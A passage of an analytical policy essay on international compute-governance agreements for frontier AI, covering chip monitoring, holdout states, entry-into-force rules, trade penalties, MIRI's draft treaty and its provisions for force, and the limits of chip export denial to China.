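Shavit's remedy is to track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a secret stock. That would work for new chips if the producing countries took part, but it would do little about chips that a holdout already had or made itself. He also compares refusing an inspection to refusing a financial audit, and treats refusal as a sign of guilt. That is reasonable for a company or state that has accepted the rules, apart from the problem of honest faults. A state that never joined has refused everything from the beginning, so its refusal is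 little evidence of whether it is running a forbidden project.

Several owners could also split a training run so that each used only a small share of its chips. To detect this, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they had a single owner. This requires wide participation, because it works only if most of the world's chips are on the register.

### How the requirement changes with time

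MIRI's draft cites research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the number would fall ninefold in two years, so a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵. The tolerable pool with a 180-day delay would shrink from 80,000 chips to about 8,900. The 171,000 chips that need 85 days today would need a little over nine days.

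Governments could lower the training threshold each year to compensate, but then the rules would cover more ordinary businesses, more states would have enough chips to reach the threshold, and inspectors would have to sample more. If the world's stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold a year, protecting against the same capability would require about 60 times as many random inspections after two years, raising the number of inspectors from eight to more than 450.

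Progress can also come in unpredictable jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would cut the tolerable pool from 80,000 to about 11,000 as soon as a holdout learned of it, so the draft would restrict algorithm research as well as training.

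Mutual warning of frontier training runs gets easier as those runs grow, even though a ban on a fixed capability gets harder over the same period. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, a frontier run at the end of 2026 might use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If two rivals needed 180 days' warning, and only of runs that large, they could tolerate an unmonitored pool of about 800,000 chips, or 1.6% of the world's stock. A year later, on the same trends, they could tolerate 4 million, or about 3%. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely, because frontier runs would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

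If the leaders halt and a holdout doesn't, the holdout could catch up. Suppose it starts with a tenth of the leaders' compute and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide quarterly additions have grown since 2024. It would match the leaders' compute in ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years. If its algorithms also improved threefold a year, it could match the capability of the leaders' last models much sooner.

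| Yearly growth of the holdout's compute | Time to catch up on compute alone | Time if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| None | Never | 2.1 years |

The 1.9-fold rate comes from IFP's forecast that China's access to compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of that would come from chips designed in the United States, so participants could probably slow a holdout's growth by no longer supplying it. But as the last row shows, better algorithms could close the gap even if the holdout never got another chip.

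The times in the right-hand column may be too short. Much of the recent algorithmic progress presumably came from the leaders, who would have stopped, and a holdout would have to make its own discoveries with fewer people and chips. Growth rates can also change quickly. Epoch AI notes that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to 2.5-fold.

There is also evidence that catching up takes less time than the compute gap suggests. The IFP study puts the US advantage in training compute at 16-fold, which would take three years to close at 2.5-fold annual growth. Yet it puts Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind. IFP attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. After a halt, a holdout with access to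 the leaders' last models could keep distilling them. This might bring it level with those models quickly but help it little after that, because it could not surpass them by copying.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

Partial coverage can deter violations by making them slower, even if it can't prevent them. If monitoring left a violator with 20,000 usable chips instead of 200,000, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two years instead of 72 days. The violator would risk exposure for much longer and might finish with an outdated model.

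It can also help governments decide where to look. If manufacturers reported selling 50 million H100-equivalents and participants registered 45 million, intelligence services could concentrate on finding the other 5 million. This works only if the sales figures are accurate. If they were off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, true sales could be anywhere from 33 to 75 million, and the unregistered remainder anywhere from zero to 30 million. But errors for different manufacturers would partly cancel out, and a treaty could require better records than Epoch AI has.

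The opposing view is that partial coverage mostly burdens the states that accept it. Their developers bear the delays and the risk of leaks, while holdouts continue as before. Baker and colleagues give this some support by noting that one-sided restraint could do little to reduce some risks. For example, careful testing in one country does not remove the danger if another country's insecure AI system would help terrorists everywhere. They also report that American and Chinese lawmakers appear to have retreated from stricter AI proposals for fear of falling behind.

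How much ground participants lose to holdouts depends on what the rules require. If American developers had to delay each new model by six months, they would lose nearly all of a 6.5-month lead. A three-week test would use up about a tenth of it. Losing ground is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country and a fairly weak objection to a short test, especially if the developer would have done most of the testing anyway.

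How much participation is enough also depends on whether one developer's caution can reduce the total risk. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and following safety rules would halve that chance. Without rules, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. It falls to 4.9% if all five follow the rules and to 5.9% if only four do, so four participants would achieve nearly four-fifths of the benefit.

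The fifth developer might become more reckless if the others slowed down. If its risk doubled to 4%, the total risk would be 7.8%, which is still lower than with no rules. The benefit would disappear only if its risk roughly tripled. These percentages are invented, but the example shows that critics of safety rules would have to establish that holdouts would react strongly enough to cancel the participants' improvement, not just that holdouts would gain some advantage.

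This reasoning does not apply to a cap or a halt. If four developers stop, the fifth can still build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. The four only delay it, and they give up their own models in the meantime. A halt with a serious holdout is therefore worth joining only if the delay is valuable in itself, for example because researchers could use it to learn how to make such systems safe. MIRI estimates that the United States and China could gain a couple of years this way without enforcement elsewhere. Its draft says that even a five-year pause may be too short and prepares for one that lasts decades.

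## What can participants do about holdouts?

Participants can design an agreement that takes effect without every state, reward states for joining, restrict trade with those that stay out, refuse to sell them chips or, in the most extreme proposal, attack their data centers. These measures are most effective against states that import chips. They are less effective against China and have very little effect on the United States, the two states whose refusal would do the most damage.

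### Who can stop an agreement from starting?

The CTBT cannot take effect until all 44 states named in it have ratified it. These states took part in the 1994–1996 negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010). They include Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (UNODA, *History of the Treaty*). Until they ratified, each had the same power to block the treaty as the United States.

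Under this rule, ratifications by other states can't make up for one missing from the required 44. In September 2021, 170 states had ratified, but eight of the 44 had not (Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021)). By July 2026 the total had risen to 179, but the number missing from the 44 had also risen, to nine, because Russia had revoked its ratification. The treaty lets the states that have ratified meet every year to agree on ways to speed up ratification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, but these meetings can't replace the missing ratifications.

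The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set thresholds for taking effect rather than naming states that had to ratify. It needed 55 ratifications, including ones from industrialized countries that had together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, refused in 2001, but the treaty could still take effect without it. Russia had about 17%, and without both countries only 47% would have been left. The US refusal therefore gave Russia a de facto veto, and the protocol took effect only in February 2005, after Russia ratified.

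A compute agreement could similarly require, say, 20 states that together hold a certain share of the world's AI compute. A state with share s can block an agreement that requires share q if 1 − s is less than q. The table uses Epoch AI's estimated shares of 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else.

| Required share | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Who could supply the required share? |
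|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | No | The United States alone, or all the others without it |
| 55% | Yes | No | The United States alone |
| 80% | Yes | No | The United States with China, or with nearly half of the other states' compute |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Only a group that includes both and most of the rest |

If the agreement took effect once states with 55% of the world's compute had joined, the United States could block it alone but China could not. That might suit safety rules for leading developers, most of which are American, but it would make little sense for a mutual warning system between the two countries. China could block the agreement only if the required share exceeded 90%, and then small groups of other states could block it too. A simpler rule would require the United States, China, and states with half of the remaining compute to join. The agreement would then start with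 91% of the world's compute, and no third state could block it alone unless it held more than half of the remainder.

These vetoes depend on which dataset negotiators use. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* gives the United States half of the world's compute in summer 2025 and ranks China seventh, behind India. China's 400,000 petaflops would be about 0.5% of the total. On that count, the United States could still block a 55% rule but could no longer meet it alone, and China would have almost no weight. According to the same article, China has 46% of the world's AI data clusters, so a rule that counted clusters would give it a lot of weight. Governments would therefore have to agree on a dataset before they could agree on a percentage.

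Participants would also need to choose a date for counting chips. The Kyoto Protocol used a fixed year, but AI chips accumulate too fast for that to work well. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the chips counted on a given date make up only 38% of the stock a year later and 15% after two years. An annual recount would be more accurate, but a state could gain a veto by building data centers during the negotiations.

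For a cap on training runs, a share of world compute is the wrong test for when the treaty takes effect, because one actor with a small share can still complete a banned run. The rule could instead require ratification by every state where an actor controls more chips than the regime can tolerate. That would fit the cap's purpose, but any of those states could keep the treaty from taking effect, as in the CTBT. The parties could reduce this problem by starting monitoring as soon as the United States and China ratify, and applying the cap only when the other required states have joined.

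### Starting with two states and rewarding the rest

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical path that starts with the largest chip holders. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including data-center locations, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries could make voluntary declarations in the same format, and binding limits would come later. MIRI does not present this path as a recommendation.

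This approach prevents smaller states from delaying the start, and the first two members would already have about four-fifths of the world's compute. MIRI expects them to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where those offers are not enough.

A reward for joining a treaty works only if a state can't get it without joining. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already have American permission to buy advanced chips, so offering them chips would add little unless the United States made future chip licenses depend on accepting international monitoring. It could do this, since its chip deals with both countries already include security and reporting requirements, but it would then be using its own export policy to recruit members for an international body.

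Participants can also offer holdouts financial help. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty within the next two years. A compute agreement could fund members' monitoring equipment or give them free time on monitored chips. Neither would replace the data-center tenants that a host country like Malaysia could lose to countries without inspectors, but fewer tenants would leave as more competing host countries joined.

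### When are trade penalties credible?

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and later from importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett has used it to explain how a treaty can enforce itself, which happens when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by staying out. In his models, treaties without such trade restrictions tend to stay small when the benefits of full cooperation would be largest, because each state prefers to let others bear the costs.

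Trade penalties can give states a reason to join, but only if enough others have joined. Suppose there are ten states, each loses 5 units by accepting monitoring, and an outsider loses 1 unit for every member that restricts trade with it. If the agreement has three members, an outsider loses only 3 units and stays out, and the members would also do better to leave. If it has seven members, an outsider loses 7 units and joins. Each new member increases the loss for the remaining outsiders, until all ten have joined. A minimum number of members for entry into force helps because states can promise to join without being stuck in an agreement of three.

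Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. If each member loses half a unit for every holdout it stops trading with, six holdouts would mean a loss of 3 units per member. Threats are therefore most believable when there are few holdouts and none is an important trading partner.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed proposal of this kind for AI. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or individual projects, for meeting international oversight standards. Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. A government would have to supervise every developer and data center on its territory, because one serious failure could shut all its exporters out of foreign markets.

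An AI import ban would be much harder to apply to ordinary goods than to services. A customs laboratory can find controlled chemicals in a refrigerator, but it can't tell from a shirt whether an AI system designed it or scheduled its delivery. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a similar difficulty with goods made using the controlled chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that banning those goods was not feasible. The ban would probably work for services such as access to a model, where customers know the supplier.

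Under William Nordhaus's proposal for climate clubs, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers, so nobody has to trace the carbon in each product. In his modeling, the only stable clubs without penalties were ones that cut emissions very little, while small tariffs could hold together a large club that cut them substantially. An AI club could likewise charge a uniform tariff on all imports from holdouts.

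The stakes in AI could be too high for a tariff to work. A 5% tariff on $300 billion of exports costs at most $15 billion a year, and a government that expected a lasting military or economic advantage from AI might gladly pay that. A tariff seems better suited to enforcing safety tests or inspections than to enforcing a halt, because a government gives up less by accepting tests or inspections.

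Trade penalties are also more credible against some holdouts than others. A threat against Malaysia would be believable because its economy depends on trade and its data centers serve foreign customers. A ban on AI-made goods would hardly affect the Gulf states, which mainly export oil and gas. China is a major supplier to almost every potential member, though it would probably suffer more than the United States if the chip trade broke down. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A ban on AI from the United States would cut members off from the companies that own most of the world's AI compute, so few governments would carry it out.

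### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft relies on stronger measures than tariffs. It notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it compares the danger of a single superintelligence built by a non-party to that of a nuclear war.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
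| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

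Members would register these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models that exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

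The draft also tries to stop owners from dividing a cluster into small groups. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Google's experiment with training across four American regions used only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is below the bandwidth threshold, but its chips would still have counted as one cluster because they worked together. Inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

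A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and all the council's active decisions would require consensus. These include challenge inspections, which would require a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a 15-member council that can order an inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. This would make it harder for a great power to block an inspection, but might also make the great powers less likely to join. The draft's 15 articles don't specify which ratifications would bring it into force.

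Under both versions, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. They would also need authorization to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process. That category includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so strict enforcement would affect far more than AI. Non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips in member states, though MIRI suggests members could end this access too if necessary.

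If these measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions." The member would need credible evidence that a state or other actor was building superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change the government. The council would review the action, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand.

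The threshold for force is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Article II presumes that unauthorized development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. Combined with the article on protective actions, this presumption could make a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, grounds for a strike. The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a university over a modest training run, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether its action met that requirement.

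Members could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which they would have to destroy or hand over their larger chip clusters and their advanced chipmaking equipment. A former member would remain subject to protective actions. The draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the NPT.

### Does refusing to sell chips work?

Chip denial depends on where a holdout gets its chips and how many it already has.

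| Holdout | Main sources of chips | Likely effect of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and similar hosts | Imports, mostly for foreign customers | Stops growth, but installed chips keep working |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Imports under American licenses | Strong while their largest data centers are still plans, weaker once the chips arrive |
| China | Imports, rentals abroad, smuggling and its own factories | Slows growth considerably but leaves enough chips for frontier training |
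| The United States | American designs made mostly in Taiwan with foreign memory and machines | Severe in theory, but its suppliers are unlikely to try |

The United States depends on foreign suppliers more than its share of the world's compute suggests. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle stop it from getting new AI chips. But they would lose their most important customers by doing so, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support.

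The American government is in a strong position to deny chips to others because one American company designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's chips make up about half of the AI chips installed worldwide but as much as two-thirds of the capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Denial therefore depends heavily on Washington's current policy. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls on China, describes how the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would loosen them by approving sales of Nvidia's H200.

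China's own chip production is the main limit on denial. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The computing power of Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each is roughly one-seventh as powerful.

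The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls tightened in December 2024 or smuggled in later. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

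Even a small share of Nvidia's output is enough to exceed a training cap. At the rate used earlier, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days and reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, but these could still complete the larger run in four months. Denial could therefore preserve an American lead but fail to enforce either limit.

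Huawei's chips may be less useful for training than this calculation implies. Half of the 2026 chips use slower memory and are designed for one stage of running finished models. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips but says they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost. A government determined to keep training during a halt would presumably pay that cost.

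Denial would still slow China down. Adding 880,000 H100-equivalents a year to the roughly 3.6 million it has at home would increase its stock by 24%. If the leaders stopped while China had a tenth of their compute, China would need nearly 11 years to match them growing 24% a year, instead of 2.5 years at the recent pace of worldwide growth. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten that time, and if algorithms improved threefold a year, China could match the capability of the leaders' last models in less than two years anyway.

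### The Pax Silica declaration

In November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect the supply chains behind AI. This could make chip denial easier to organize. The signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE (VOA, 2026). All of them take part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use it as leverage.

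The declaration of Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition, covers sensitive technology and the ports, power systems and networks that the supply chains need. Its signatories promise to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. None of the commitments VOA describes involves counting the signatories' own chips, opening data centers to inspectors, limiting training or telling each other what their chips are computing.

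It also lacks some of the countries that a denial policy would need most. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, did not sign. Neither did the Netherlands, the home of ASML, or Malaysia, an important transit point for smuggled chips. The cooperation against smuggling could still help a monitoring regime, since a chip that leaves the legal supply chain may also disappear from a register.

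When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country. But after the signing, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. China, the second most important participant, might therefore refuse to join an agreement built on Pax Silica. The initiative could also weaken the incentive to accept monitoring, because a state that gets secure access to American technology through Pax Silica has less reason to open its data centers in exchange for that access.

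### Objections to coercion

A state might reasonably object to rules that others can change without its consent. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for every member, while the others could only make recommendations. The earlier text protects members more, since any one of them could defeat an amendment by objecting. The problem is more basic with non-parties, which have accepted no limit on their chips.

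MIRI argues that a government building superintelligence endangers everyone, so the project isn't purely an internal matter. This argument is strong if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but it gives much less support to coercion for lesser aims. A state that skips a safety test or refuses to report its chip count may be acting irresponsibly, but few people would consider that a reason to cut off its computers, let alone attack it.

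A ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP would leave access to AI unequal, because countries that already have powerful models would keep them and the rest could not train their own. The NPT has a similar imbalance between the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers and everyone else. MIRI responds that members could still run existing models on monitored chips, and many of those models are free to download. But the United States and China would control the terms, and a country whose hospitals or businesses depended on AI might hesitate to rely on those two countries. Guaranteeing every member a minimum amount of monitored computing would make the agreement fairer.

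The threat of force could also make some states less willing to join. An attacker could use a register of chip clusters, meant to guide inspectors, to choose targets, and MIRI lists easier disabling as one of the advantages of gathering chips in a few places. Members would promise not to retaliate against a protective action, but non-parties would not. The article also relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defense, which refers to an armed attack. It is at best disputed whether a training run could justify a strike before any attack, and an agreement among members cannot settle that question for a non-party.

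Threats of force are also least credible against the United States and China, which have the most chips, because both have nuclear weapons and a strike on either would risk a far larger war. A threat against a smaller state would be easier to carry out, but outside observers usually can't tell what a data center is computing, and a mistaken strike would be much worse than a mistaken inspection. MIRI replies that countries already use force in this way, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. It argues that written limits make misuse less likely and that clear threats deter better than vague ones. Clear threats may deter better, but they could also lead a holdout to hide its chips underground sooner.

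Denying a country chips gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as Chinese companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). More customers could also improve Huawei's software, since developers who are short of compute have to find and fix its weaknesses. Once a holdout can supply itself, participants can no longer put pressure on it by threatening to stop selling it chips.

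However, restrictions on manufacturing equipment have limited China's ability to meet demand for advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, it estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up from about 1 million in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Participants would therefore have more leverage over China before its memory factories expand.
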